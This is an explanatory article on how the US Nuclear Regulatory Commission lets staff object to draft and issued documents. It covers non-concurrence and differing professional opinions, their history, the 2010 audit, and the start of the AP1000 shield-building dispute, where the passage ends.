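# The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Non-Concurrence Process

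## How an NRC document is approved, and how staff can object

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power, has a non-concurrence process that lets employees record their disagreement with a document while it is still a draft. Managers must normally consider the objection before they issue the document, but they can answer it and issue the document unchanged.

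At the NRC, "concurrence" is the agreement that reviewers record on a draft before anyone signs it. Management Directive 10.158, the agency's internal rulebook for the non-concurrence process, defines a non-concurrence as an eligible employee's formal disagreement with a document under that review (NRC, 2020).

### What the NRC decides, and who decides it

The NRC issues most of its decisions as documents. A licence allows a company to build or run a reactor, and an amendment changes the licence's terms. A safety evaluation gives the technical and legal grounds on which staff approve or refuse an application. Inspection reports record what inspectors find at a plant. The agency also makes and enforces regulations, and plans its response to accidents (NRC, 2026). When a question is too large for staff to settle, they send the Commission a paper, often with a recommendation.

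The Commission proper is five people. The President appoints them and the Senate confirms them, for terms of five years, according to World Nuclear News' *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission launches reorganisation*. One of them, currently Ho Nieh, is the chair. (In ordinary use "the NRC" means the whole agency and "the Commission" means these five.)

The highest staff official is the Executive Director for Operations (EDO), who reports to the Commission. Mike King has held the job since June 2025, at first as acting EDO, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). The EDO oversees the headquarters offices, each led by a director, and the regional offices, each led by a regional administrator. A large office contains divisions, and a division contains branches. A branch chief directly supervises a group of engineers or other specialists.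 Division directors and the people above them generally belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the US civil service, whose members the NRC calls "senior executives". A few offices, including the Office of the General Counsel (the agency's lawyers), report to the Commission instead of the EDO.

Some office names changed in 2026, when the NRC regrouped its work around new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. Its plan, outlined in the NRC's *Changes Ahead*, included a new Office of Advanced Reactors and a separate office for a chief reactor inspector. Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026), called this the agency's most significant reorganisation since 1987. By September, the Senate Appropriations Committee had referred to it as complete in a letter (2026).

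### One safety evaluation, from author to signature

For example, a utility might want more time to repair an emergency diesel generator, which powers a reactor's safety equipment if the plant loses its connection to the grid. The plant's licence requires it to shut down if one of these generators is out of service for more than three days, and the utility asks the NRC to extend that limit to fourteen. The plant, people and numbers are invented, but the approval process follows the NRC's *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020), the working instructions of the office that licenses reactors.

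The application goes to a project manager, who coordinates the review and asks the relevant technical branches for help. An electrical engineer checks whether the plant would still have enough power with one generator out of service for two weeks. A risk analyst estimates how much the longer repair adds to the chance of an accident. Each writes a portion of the safety evaluation, and the project manager writes the remaining sections and combines them all. The evaluation must support several findings, including reasonable assurance that the plant can operate under the new terms "without endangering the health and safety of the public".

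In this example, the engineer accepts fourteen days only because the utility says it will bring in a spare generator and test it before each long repair starts. She writes this into her portion as a condition of the licence. In the combined draft, the project manager changes the condition to a commitment, which is a written promise by the utility that the NRC cannot enforce in the way it can enforce a licence. He has a good reason, because a condition imposed by the NRC can look like a partial refusal of the application, and the agency might then have to publish a notice offering the utility a hearing. The engineer also has a good reason for wanting a condition, since the safety case depends on the spare generator being there.

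The project manager next assembles a package containing a cover letter, the amendment, the revised licence pages, the safety evaluation and a public notice. The concurrence block goes with it. This is a grid that lists each office that must agree to the package, the person answering for that office, and the date that person agreed. For the generator, the block might look like this, with the names left out and a column added for what each person checks.

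| Reviewer | What the reviewer checks | Date of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager | The package as a whole | 2 June |
| Licensing assistant | Wording, format, licence pages, public notices | 4 June |
| Chief, risk branch | The estimate of added risk | 12 May, through the branch's own text |
| Chief, electrical branch | Power supply and the spare generator | |
| Lawyer, Office of the General Counsel | Whether the decision would stand up legally | 9 June |
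| Chief, licensing branch | Everything above, then signs | |

The risk branch has an earlier date because the project manager made no substantive changes to its text, and in that case the NRC counts a branch's original contribution as its agreement. The electrical text did change in substance, so the electrical branch has to agree to the full package, and its box is empty.

The last person in the grid is the document signer, who is also responsible for the document's content. The chief of the project manager's branch usually signs an ordinary licence amendment, while the division director, one level up, signs a refusal. The EDO signs papers to the Commission from the offices under the EDO, and the Chairman signs replies to letters that members of Congress address to the Chairman or the Commission.

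Real concurrence blocks can be much longer than the invented one. The block for the 2020 licensing procedure has 19 entries. Sixteen people agreed between 11 and 26 September 2019. The lawyer's entry is dated 15 July 2020, nearly ten months later, and a note links it to a correction that the office was to make in the next revision. The procedure was signed on 31 July. A document can therefore wait months after most people have agreed to it, though the dates do not show why this one did.

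Under the same 2020 procedure, the office aimed to finish at least 95 percent of licensing actions for operating reactors within a year and all of them within two, apart from certain exclusions, and it had to explain to Congress when it missed these targets. An engineer who withholds agreement in the eleventh month therefore raises a scheduling problem for the people in charge of the package as well as a safety question.

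### What a reviewer's agreement vouches for

A set of initials in the block carries a fairly exact meaning. NRC's *Correspondence Management* (2011), a handbook on preparing official documents, tells reviewers to concur when they agree with three propositions:

- The technical content in their own area of responsibility is accurate.
- The overall approach of the document is appropriate.
- The document is consistent with the NRC's programmes and policies in their area.

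The 2011 handbook was set to expire in 2016, but the NRC directive on non-concurrence uses the same test, almost word for word, to describe an employee who has come to agree.

Two of the three propositions cover only the reviewer's own field, so a lawyer, for example, does not vouch for the risk estimate. Under the handbook, reviewers should also leave alone any wording that doesn't affect technical accuracy, so disliking the prose is not a reason to hold up a package.

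The proposition about overall approach is broader, and the engineer's objection in the generator case depends on it. Every electrical calculation in the combined draft may be unchanged from her version, but she objects to basing the approval on a promise. A reviewer who thinks the approach is wrong should not concur merely because the figures are right.

The box in the example belongs to the engineer's branch chief. If the chief sides with the project manager and initials the package, the concurrence block will show no trace of her doubt. The right to file a non-concurrence therefore extends beyond the people listed in the block. Under the NRC directive, the document's author can file one, and so can anyone assigned to supply content or review it. The engineer qualifies because she wrote part of the evaluation.

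### Four ways to disagree

The engineer would first discuss her differing view informally with her immediate supervisor. The NRC expects employees to do this early, and expects such conversations to settle most disputes. She might persuade her chief, who might then persuade the project manager to restore the condition. They might also find a new compromise.

An employee who can't resolve a concern with her own chief can take it to someone more senior. NRC's *Open Door Policy* (2015) allows any employee to take a work-related concern to any manager in the agency, a Commissioner or the Chairman without asking a supervisor's permission. The concern need not involve a document; it can be a personal matter that affects her work. She can raise it in person or in writing, and the manager should try to keep her name confidential if she asks, although the policy lists cases where that won't be possible.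 A Commissioner may have to decline to discuss a subject that is part of a case the Commission will judge.

Under the Open Door Policy, the manager should listen, answer questions and help as far as is practical. The policy's weakness is that it does not require a written decision on the merits. Employees can use the policy before or during a formal case, but do not have to try it first.

A non-concurrence is the formal way to object to a document that is still in draft. The engineer explains in writing why she disagrees, and managers consider her reasons before the signer issues the amendment. If her name were on the list of reviewers, she could instead ask to have it removed, but the NRC treats that as a different act that does not start the non-concurrence process.

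Once the signer has issued the amendment, the fourteen-day limit is the agency's position. An objection to it is then a differing professional opinion (DPO), which has its own directive and a more elaborate review. Contractors as well as employees can file a DPO (NRC, 2023), although contractors cannot file a non-concurrence.

*Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, an NRC slide presentation for staff, distinguishes non-concurrences, which object to a draft, from DPOs, which object to an established position. While the evaluation is a draft, the engineer is asking colleagues to change a text on which no plant yet relies, and considering her objection mainly causes delay. After the amendment is issued, she is asking the agency to reopen a decision it has announced, and the utility may already have planned a two-week repair around it. Staff may also be able to use a DPO, but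 not a non-concurrence, to challenge a long-standing agency position when nobody is drafting anything about it.

Employees can file a non-concurrence only once the formal package starts going to reviewers. Until then, an engineer who disagrees with an early working draft has to rely on conversation or the Open Door Policy. An employee whose non-concurrence is unsuccessful can raise the same objection again as a DPO once the document is issued.

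### How often staff object formally

Very few disagreements reach either of the formal routes in the NRC's Differing Views Program, the non-concurrence process and DPOs. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and staff bring a formal differing view about ten times a year or fewer, according to the EDO, Mike King, in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). If "thousands" means at least two thousand, staff formally object to at most about one decision in two hundred.

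The low rate is hard to interpret. Much of the NRC's output is routine and unlikely to draw objections. The rate is also consistent with staff settling disagreements through informal discussion, as the agency intends, but it is equally consistent with staff often deciding that an objection is not worth the trouble. King's figure combines non-concurrences and DPOs, so there may be only a handful of either in a given year.

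## Differing professional opinions: objecting to a position already taken

The NRC has let employees formally challenge its settled positions through the Differing Professional Opinions (DPO) programme since 1980, but it had no agency-wide process for challenging a draft until 2006.

### How the programme began

In January 1976 Robert Pollard, an electrical engineer in the office that licensed reactors, resigned from the NRC. He made allegations about reactor safety and claimed that the agency's management disregarded the views of individual staff. William Anders, then the chairman, first heard about it from Mike Wallace of CBS during the filming of an interview, according to NRC (1976), which announced an investigation.

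Three weeks after that announcement, Anders set out the Open Door Policy in a memorandum to staff. The timing suggests the two may be connected. In December Lee Gossick, the EDO, added a memorandum explaining how staff could take a safety concern up through their own office and, if that failed, to him or the Commission.

Critics thought these arrangements were too loose. NRC's *A Survey of Policies and Procedures* (1978), which the agency's own analysts compiled, collects some of their complaints. The law firm Hogan & Hartson had called the procedures "ambiguous, slow moving, and unsatisfactory" from the staff's viewpoint. Senator Patrick Leahy's 1977 report on federal whistleblowers observed that the open door had no written guidelines, so its success depended on each office director's commitment. The analysts saw no sign that the existing procedures were adequate. They noted that none of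 the three channels open to all staff included a check on whether the issue had been resolved.

The analysts also looked at how other organisations handled dissent. At the State Department, any employee could send a message to the Secretary of State through the Dissent Channel, and the department aimed to answer in writing within 30 days. The Food and Drug Administration had tried having peers review professional disputes, but employees declined to take part, reportedly because they feared reprisal. The analysts used such examples to draw up criteria for a workable system, including written procedures, feedback to the person objecting, and time to prepare a case, all of which are in the DPO rules today.

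The agency then published a draft for comment, *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*, which described speaking up as "not only the right but the duty" of every employee and promised to make each opinion public with the agency's final response. On 29 April 1980 the new chairman, John Ahearne, wrote to two outsiders who had pressed for the policy that the Commission had just approved it (Ahearne 1980). The staff union still had to negotiate its terms, and he hoped the negotiations would be done by July or August. The NRC published the policy as a chapter of its internal manual the same year.

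### The extra stage, 1988 to 2004

After a review in 1987, the NRC added a less formal first stage, the "differing professional view" (DPV). Employees had to file a DPV with the head of their office or region before they could take the same issue to the EDO or the Commission as a DPO. NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (1992), the report of a later review panel, credited the new stage with settling issues that would previously have needed a decision at the top of the agency. In the 1987 survey, about half the staff believed that filing a DPO could damage their careers. The panel saw some improvement in the atmosphere since then, but could not tell whether the small number of filings reflected agreement among staff or a reluctance to expose mistakes.

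The process for a differing professional view was supposed to take 49 days, including 30 for a three-person panel to make a recommendation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) found that only one of the seven offices it examined met the milestones. One office director took seven months to give a decision that was due in a week. One employee's differing professional opinion had been open for about nine years. A former employee told the auditors that a panel member assigned to check the disputed calculations had done the original calculations himself.

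Some of the auditors' findings rest on interviews with only 27 people who had used the process. Eleven of the 21 who gave an opinion thought the programme ineffective, yet 18 filers said they would use it again, some to make sure that an important issue got full consideration. The auditors also established that the agency had no accurate list of its own differing professional opinions, which is harder to attribute to filers' disappointment.

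The EDO appointed another panel, which produced NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002). The panel counted 39 DPVs and 8 DPOs since 1994. The programme was slow and many users distrusted it. The panel concluded that the two stages duplicated each other, and recommended dropping the DPV, putting one manager in charge of the programme and aiming to close every case within 120 calendar days. It also proposed special awards for two filers whose objections had improved regulatory decisions.

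The NRC adopted the main recommendations in its 16 May 2004 revision of Management Directive 10.159 (NRC, 2004). Employees could now file a differing professional opinion (DPO) directly. An office director or regional administrator decided the case with advice from a panel, and the Executive Director for Operations (EDO) or the Commission heard any appeal. Routine cases were to take 60 days and complex ones 120.

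### How a DPO works

The NRC kept that basic structure in its July 2023 directive, the source of the steps below. The time goals predate March 2026, when the agency shortened its deadlines.

Suppose the NRC has issued the generator amendment without the condition the engineer wanted, and she decides to contest it. She can file a differing professional opinion (DPO), as almost all employees can. The exceptions are Commissioners and a few people in confidential or policy-making posts. A lawyer representing the agency in a case also can't file a DPO about the matters in dispute there. Contractors can file, but they cannot appeal.

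The engineer must normally discuss the problem with managers before filing. She then completes a form that asks what the agency's position is, which document established it, why she disagrees, what could happen if the agency does not adopt her view, and what alternatives she proposes. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can suggest people for the panel. Her supervisor should give her an agreed amount of working time for this. The 2000 audit described a supervisor who refused an employee time to write a DPV, which the employee then never filed.

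An employee can't file a differing professional opinion (DPO) anonymously. The NRC may refer an anonymous submission to its investigators or to the adviser who handles safety allegations, but it will not treat it as a DPO. The 1978 analysts had argued that an employee who pursues an objection must eventually be accountable for defending it. A panel can also examine a technical argument better if it can question the person making it. An employee who wants confidentiality can give an unsigned DPO to a manager or to the programme manager, who submits it and relays questions and answers. A frightened employee therefore needs to trust at least one manager, and confidentiality is limited because anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act.

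The programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement, which ran the programme, screen the submission. They turn away personnel grievances, allegations of misconduct, matters under review by the Commission, and repeats of an earlier DPO with no significant new information. They also turn away objections to drafts, because a position counts as established only once it appears in a signed and dated official record.

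Since 2023 the programme manager has also been able to try "rapid resolution", usually by arranging a meeting between the employee and the official who would decide her case. If they agree on a way forward and she withdraws the DPO, the case ends. This could save months of work, but it leaves colleagues less to learn from, because the NRC restricts the files of withdrawn cases to internal use and does not post them on its internal DPO website.

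If the meeting fails, the case goes to a panel, normally of three people. One of them should come from the engineer's list if she supplied one. The chair must be a senior executive or a senior-level adviser, normally from an office other than the one handling the case, and can't be the engineer's supervisor or her supervisor's boss. No member should have authority over her. As far as possible, the panel should also exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position. This addresses the complaint about the man checking his own calculations, but it allows exceptions, and in a narrow specialism the people best able to judge a position may well have worked on it.

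The panel meets the engineer and writes a short summary of her concerns for her to correct and agree to. This is a useful safeguard, since some filers told the auditors in 2000 that panels had left out issues they raised. She can't add a new objection later unless both the director of the Office of Enforcement and the deciding official approve. The panel then reviews records and interviews people, and can seek help from outside experts, such as those at the national laboratories. It should not consider her qualifications or possible motives.

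The panel's report is only advice. The decision normally belongs to the director of the office, or the administrator of the region, that produced the disputed document, although either can delegate it to a deputy. In the generator case, the head of the office that issued the amendment would decide. So only the review is independent. The engineer receives a written decision with reasons, and the panel's report goes into the same file, so a later reader can compare the two if the director overrules the panel.

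While a differing professional opinion (DPO) is under review, the employee who submitted it must still carry out any work that follows from the contested decision. The directive does not automatically suspend that decision, but managers should act, as appropriate, on a DPO that seems to raise an immediate safety problem.

If the engineer loses, she has 15 business days to appeal. The EDO hears appeals from offices that report to the EDO, and the Commission hears appeals from offices that report to the Commission. The official who made the first decision submits a statement of views. A second panel isn't required, and the EDO can choose how to conduct the review. An appeal therefore takes the final decision away from the office that wrote the document, but it doesn't guarantee another independent technical review. The programme allows no further appeal.

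### Six months, if all goes to plan

The 2023 directive has a goal for each stage before an appeal, and together they account for the whole schedule:

| Stage | Who is responsible | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Programme manager and director of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | Programme manager, with the filer and the deciding official | 10 |
| Choosing the panel | Programme manager, with the filer, the deciding official and the director of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
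| Review and report | Panel | 75 |
| Decision | Office director or regional administrator | 30 |
| Total | | 135 |

That is 27 working weeks, or a little over six months. The goal for an appeal is another 77 business days. An employee who used her full 15 days to prepare an appeal could wait more than ten months for a final answer, even if the agency met every target.

The goal was shorter in 2004, when a complex case was allowed 120 calendar days, or about four months. Going past that limit required the approval of the EDO or the Commission, whereas under the 2023 rules the director of the Office of Enforcement could extend the first decision. The longer schedule may have been more realistic. The 2002 panel had found that staff frequently missed the old deadlines and that the resulting false expectations caused frustration. Panel members also have their ordinary jobs, and more than half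 of the 135 days goes to their review. A manager inside the office could probably answer faster, but would lack the distance from the original decision that makes the panel worth having.

At the end, the programme manager assembles a case file containing the original submission, the memorandum appointing the panel, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal papers. The agency keeps it for 30 years in ADAMS, its electronic record system. Publication is no longer automatic, as the agency had promised in its draft policy. The filer can request it, but the deciding official makes the final decision on what to release.

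### The gap before a document is signed

The DPO process is little help to an engineer who finds the problem while the safety evaluation is still a draft. The 2004 directive's definition of a DPO included disagreement with "a proposed or an established agency practice", which an employee could reasonably have read as covering drafts. But if staff were still reviewing the issue, the programme manager could return the DPO as premature and would then pass the concern to the senior manager overseeing the review, who was supposed to consider it. No panel would examine it, and the directive did not require anyone to send the engineer a reasoned reply. The 2015 revision emphasised that the programme was for established positions, and the 2023 version excludes matters under staff review outright.

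The engineer could also attach her written concerns to the draft. Chairman Joseph Hendrie had told senior staff in 1977 that such remarks would go to higher management with the proposed position. The NRC still permitted this in 2004, but described it as informal and separate from the DPO process. The directive set no deadline for considering an attachment and did not require the document's signer to answer it.

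Beyond that, a reviewer depended on her own office's procedure, and in 1978 the NRC analysts had found that these procedures differed widely. In the office that licensed reactors, a reviewer who disagreed with a developing staff position could take the issue up to the division director, who had to give a written decision with reasons. The office then sent the exchange to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the agency on safety, and put it in the public document room. In Region III, a supervisor had five working days to answer a written objection, and an employee who remained dissatisfied could appeal to the regional director and then to headquarters. The research office had groups that discussed its projects. The analysts listed no special procedure for any other office. The agency's draft DPO policy let offices keep writing their own procedures if these were consistent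 with the agency's.

In 2004, the engineer could be sure of an independent panel only after the signer had issued the amendment. Under its own timetable, the agency then had up to four months to decide whether she had been right.

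## The interim process of 2006 and the audit of 2010

On 29 November 2006 the EDO issued a draft of Management Directive 10.158, which gave the whole agency a single non-concurrence procedure. Staff had to follow the draft immediately, even if their own office had a different procedure. The NRC expected to finalise it after about a year but took more than seven.

### Why the agency wanted a single procedure

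The agency explained in a blog post that it wanted to standardise its offices' differing procedures (NRC, 2014). The differences could matter for a package that needs agreement from several offices, such as the generator amendment, because an engineer in one office and a risk analyst in another might object to the same draft but have different rights to a reply.

The Commission also wanted to hear about disagreements. A Commission document of 30 June 2006 stated that staff papers should include "any significant differing opinions that arose during the process". The NRC handbook that accompanied the draft directive cited this statement and required staff to send the Commission the records of every non-concurrence on a paper, including those that employees had withdrawn. But staff could send the records as background information, and the EDO could decide whether the paper itself would mention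 the objection.

### The filer, the sponsor and the signer

If informal discussion failed, the formal procedure had three parts, which the generator case can illustrate.

The engineer would first tell her supervisor and the document sponsor, the manager or team leader responsible for originating the document and controlling changes to it. She would write "Non-Concur" on the concurrence page with her initials and the date. Because the electrical branch's box belongs to her chief, she would ask the sponsor to add one for her. In Section A of Form 757 she would give her reasons and could propose an alternative, such as restoring the licence condition. Her supervisor would complete Section B, where comments were optional, and send the form to the sponsor.

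The sponsor then answered the objection in Section C. The sponsor could ask other offices for expert help, but the sponsor's own organisation decided what to change. If the sponsor revised the document, it went back to the engineer and to everyone who had already agreed to it. If not, the sponsor was to record the reasons and return the package to the reviewers with the form behind the concurrence page.

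Finally, the document signer reviewed the objection and the answer, and either signed the document or sent it back to the sponsor for more work. This review moved up a level if the sponsor and signer were the same person. If the signer was not a senior executive, the review went to the first senior executive above the signer. In the generator case, the chief of the licensing branch would sign the amendment, but the division director would normally review the engineer's objection.

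The weakness of this arrangement was that sponsors answered criticism of documents they controlled. In the generator case, the sponsor might well be the project manager's own chief, who would have to judge a subordinate's change and would also want to finish the package on time. But the sponsor knew the document and could correct it faster than an outsider, who would first have to learn the case.

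The signer's review was the main safeguard, but the signer could also help shape the sponsor's answer before reviewing it. The handbook encouraged the sponsor to confer with the signer before completing Section C so that the package wouldn't keep going back and forth, which probably saved time. The process did not require anyone other than the managers responsible for the document to examine the objection, whereas a DPO went to a panel.

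The handbook set no time limit for any of this. The sponsor had to adjust the document's schedule if necessary, and managers could not hold anyone who had tried to follow the procedure responsible for a delay. The handbook acknowledged that some reviewers can't formulate a concern clearly until they see the package. A document passing from one reviewer to the next had to stop until the sponsor had proposed an answer to the concern. If several people were reviewing it at once, the sponsor could let the others continue, but had to send it to them again after any substantive change.

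An employee could withdraw a non-concurrence at any time before the document was issued. The sponsor then removed all signs of it from the concurrence page but kept the form, which was normally non-public. The handbook banned retaliation against filers, and anyone who retaliated could face disciplinary action.

### Why the draft stayed interim

The NRC wanted a year's experience with the draft before finalising it, but staff filed few non-concurrences in the first years, so the agency decided to wait for more. *Status of Recommendations* (Dingbaum, 2010), a memorandum from the official in charge of the inspector general's audits, records this explanation. The agency later set a date of June 2013 because an internal task force had recommended a broader review, after the next staff survey, of how staff raise concerns.

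The programme also had few staff. In the 2010 fiscal year, the agency assigned the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees to non-concurrences and DPOs together, and the whole Differing Views Program had a budget of $3,000, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010). The employee responsible for finalising the draft also had to rewrite the DPO directive.

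Staff used the procedure only a few times a year, so it was reasonable to want more experience of it, but the agency had no reliable way of collecting information about its use. The sponsor's organisation kept the records, and until March 2009 nobody had to send a copy of the form to the Office of Enforcement, which ran the process. Before then, the programme's managers learned of a case only if a participant told them or they found it by searching ADAMS.

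### The audit

The Office of the Inspector General, the NRC's internal watchdog, examined the process between February and June 2010 and published its report on 7 October. The auditors had planned to assess how effectively the agency dealt with objections, but widened the audit to cover whether the process was operating as intended. They reviewed the guidance, interviewed participants, searched for completed forms and compared the performance appraisals of people who had filed objections. They did not report how many objections had led to a change in a document, so the audit does not show whether the process improved the agency's decisions.

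The auditors tried to interview everyone they could identify who had taken part in a non-concurrence. They reached 43 people: 17 filers, 14 document sponsors and 12 document signers. The interviews covered the known cases well, but they were not designed to reach employees who had considered filing and decided against it. Those employees might have known the most about what discourages objections.

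Most of the filers were experienced. Eleven of the 17 were at grade 15, the top of the ordinary pay scale, or in a more senior service. Junior staff may have been more reluctant to object, or senior staff may have reviewed more documents. The grades of everyone eligible to file would help to separate these explanations, but the auditors did not give them.

The main interview results were as follows.

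| Result | Filers (of 17) | Sponsors (of 14) | Signers (of 12) | All (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood rights, roles or responsibilities | 14 | 12 | 4 | 30 (70%) |
| Misunderstood the purpose or expectations | 11 | 3 | 8 | 22 (51%) |
| Found the processing instructions incomplete | 15 | 10 | 7 | 32 (74%) |

Confusion about roles was most serious among the sponsors, because they ran the central part of the process. Twelve of the 14 misunderstood it. Some had wrongly started and submitted forms on behalf of filers, so the same person handled both the objection and the answer. Some had also decided on their own whether a form should be public, although they were meant to consult the filer.

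Some signers did not know that by signing Form 757 they were certifying that they had checked whether the answer adequately addressed the filer's concerns. This was a worrying weakness in the last safeguard, but the agency was partly to blame. It had added the signature requirement only in 2009 (Dingbaum, 2011, *Status of Recommendations*). The auditors also found that the agency's website and forms software referred to different versions of the form, with different instructions.

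The 51 percent figure for misunderstanding the purpose is harder to interpret. The auditors reported that some filers considered the process successful if management had heard and considered their view, while some signers thought raising a view was enough. The draft directive's objectives included "consideration" of differing views, so the signers' standard is clearly too low, but the filers' standard seems close to the objective. The report does not explain what the 11 filers had misunderstood.

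The 74 percent figure measures opinion about the instructions. People wanted more guidance on how to answer an objection, how to keep the filer informed and how long each step should take. The sponsor had to tell the filer the outcome, but the handbook did not call for progress reports. In a 2009 survey of NRC staff, only half of respondents answered positively when asked whether their supervisor adequately explained how differing views had been resolved. That question covered all differing views, most of which presumably never became non-concurrences.

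### The missing forms

The auditors found 20 forms filed between March 2007 and March 2010, or about seven a year. Staff were supposed to enter each one in ADAMS using a template that labelled it as a non-concurrence record. When the auditors searched for that template, they found only seven forms. They found several more with different search terms and learned of others only by talking to people. They warned that there might be more.

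Later counts were higher. By March 2011 the Office of Enforcement had found 39 records under the correct template, though it still had to check that they belonged there. By July it had identified about 50 completed forms, according to another status memorandum, Dingbaum's *Status of Recommendations* (2011). These totals don't show how many forms the auditors missed, because they include cases filed after March 2010, and the EDO had told staff in January 2011 that use of the process was increasing.

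The poor records undermined the reason for keeping the directive interim. If the agency could not find all its cases, it could not easily learn which kinds of objection took longest or whether sponsors answered objections properly. An engineer also could not rely on finding an earlier objection to a similar amendment.

The auditors attributed the problem to the design of the process, which they thought lacked any requirement for regular reviews. The NRC draft did require the director of the Office of Enforcement to conduct "periodic assessments" of whether the directive was adequate, but it set no schedule for them, and the director initially had no right to receive copies of the forms automatically.

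### Lower ratings after filing

Some filers told the auditors that their supervisors had lowered their performance ratings because they had filed a non-concurrence. So the auditors obtained all the available appraisals for the filers they had identified and compared the ratings from the periods just before and just after each filing. Scores had fallen in three instances, but nothing in the appraisals connected the lower scores with the non-concurrences.

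The comparison confirms that three ratings fell, but it can't establish why. Ratings can fall because an employee's work gets worse, a new supervisor has stricter standards or the previous year was unusually good. The auditors did not report how many appraisals they had, how many filers' scores rose or stayed the same, or how often scores fell among similar employees who had not filed.

That last figure would make a large difference. Suppose the auditors had appraisals for 17 filers. If one in six NRC employees received a lower score in an ordinary year, about three of the filers would typically receive one even if filing had no effect. If only one in fifty did, three would be far more than expected. Comparing the filers with colleagues of the same grade in the same branches would have been more informative, but with so few filers it could still have missed a moderate effect.

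The lack of written evidence in the appraisals doesn't prove that supervisors didn't retaliate, either. Retaliation was prohibited, so a supervisor who lowered a rating in revenge would have had good reason not to record the motive. Appraisals are also unlikely to show other kinds of reprisal, such as leaving someone out of meetings or giving their best work to others.

*Internal Safety Culture Task Force Final Report* (Coe, Cai and colleagues, 2009) had already recorded similar complaints. In interviews, several employees who had used either the non-concurrence process or the DPO programme reported lower ratings, reassigned work, or being marginalised by supervisors and colleagues. The task force also held 20 focus groups with about 153 employees. In around half the groups, some participants were reluctant to raise concerns because they feared a negative work environment. These accounts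 make the filers' complaints more plausible, but they are also self-reported, and the task force did not separate non-concurrence filers' experiences from DPO filers'.

The auditors concluded that the three cases supported a belief among some staff that the process carried a stigma. This conclusion is weaker than a finding that reprisals occurred, and it still depends mostly on what filers said. A belief that filing damages careers can deter people even if it is false. The agency had tried to counter this belief by giving some filers "NRC Team Player" awards, and in later studies it asked filers directly about reprisal.

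### The recommendations and the agency's reply

The auditors judged the process valuable and generally implemented as intended, despite the problems they found. They made eight recommendations in three areas.

| Area | What the auditors recommended | When they closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Define management's expectations and explain them to staff | May 2011 |
| Guidance | Add detail on answering objections, feedback, timing, the form, roles and office contacts | By March 2013 |
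| Guidance | Finalise the directive by the end of 2011 | April 2014 |
| Training and advice | Offer training that staff can use whenever they need it | November 2014 |
| Training and advice | Keep the list of office contacts up to date | May 2011 |
| Records and review | Find and track all existing forms and store them in one place | By March 2013 |
| Records and review | Create a formal system for collecting and reviewing forms | September 2011 |
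| Records and review | Assess the whole process regularly | April 2014 |

In these recommendations, the auditors asked for clearer roles but did not question whether the document sponsor should be the one to answer an objection. They also did not recommend that the agency monitor filers' ratings, although they had found three that fell.

In November 2010 the agency accepted the recommendations, except for the deadline for finalising the directive. It said that 2011 might be too soon given its workload, and offered the end of 2012. The auditors objected that the agency had promised to revise the text by the middle of 2011, and they saw no reason why it couldn't complete the formalities by December 2011. They also thought that staff might take the long delay as a sign that managers did not welcome non-concurrences. The auditors accepted the later date in May 2011.

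Some of the agency's early actions were modest. To meet the recommendation about expectations, it documented that senior managers had discussed the process at three meetings and that the EDO had sent two messages to staff. The auditors verified these activities and closed the recommendation without testing whether staff understood the process any better.

The 2011 revision of Form 757 was more substantial, adding a tracking number and a programme manager to oversee cases. It also required staff to summarise the filer's concerns in Section C and agree the summary with the filer, which made it harder to answer an objection the filer had not raised. The revision created a separate reviewer role, normally filled by the document signer. This may have reduced the sponsor's influence, but signers could also have a stake in issuing their documents. The 2020 directive put a more senior approver in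 charge and had a coordinator write the evaluation.

Finalising the directive took longer than even the agency had proposed. When the Office of Enforcement circulated a new draft in December 2012, it received 265 comments from 21 offices and 33 from individual employees. Roy Zimmerman (2013), the office's director, told the auditors in *Status of Recommendations* that some of the comments conflicted. One suggestion was to let filers comment on management's answer before the case ended, while another was to abolish the form and the formal process and rely on informal discussion. Zimmerman also wanted to use a study of other organisations and a survey of people who had taken part in non-concurrences.

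The agency's lawyers approved the new text in August 2013. The EDO's office then held it for several months while senior managers decided which offices would be responsible for the agency's internal culture. The NRC announced the final directive on 14 March 2014, but the online training was still unfinished, and the auditors closed that last recommendation in November (Dingbaum, *Status of Recommendations*, 2014). Until the March announcement, employees who objected to a draft still used the interim policy of 2006, with the agency's changes to the form.

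## The AP1000 shield building and the Diablo Canyon faults, 2010 to 2014

Two disputes under the interim procedure involved hard technical questions. In 2010 John Ma, a senior structural engineer, objected to the NRC's safety evaluation of the AP1000 shield building. In 2012 Michael Peck, the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, objected to an inspection report about earthquake faults near the plant. Managers responded to both men and issued both documents, changing only the wording. Ma and Peck each then filed a differing professional opinion (DPO).

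### The AP1000's shield building

Westinghouse designed the AP1000 reactor to cool itself after an accident without pumps. A steel containment vessel encloses the reactor, and a cylindrical shield building surrounds the vessel. The shield building has to withstand earthquakes and objects thrown by a tornado. Reviewers considered, for example, a 4,000-pound car hitting the wall at 105 miles an hour. NRC rules also require the designer to assess the effects of a large aircraft hitting the building. A tank on the roof holds 6.7 million pounds (about 3,000 tonnes) of water for cooling the containment vessel. A collapse could therefore both damage the vessel and take away its cooling water.

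Most of the wall is a sandwich about three feet thick, with concrete between two steel plates and steel bars tying the plates together. Ma (2010), in *Dissenting View on the AP1000 Shield Building Safety Evaluation Report*, described it as a type of construction new to the United States, with no design code of its own. The tie bars matter most when something pushes against the face of the wall, a load engineers call "out-of-plane shear". The concrete then tends to crack diagonally through its thickness, and the bars hold the pieces together.

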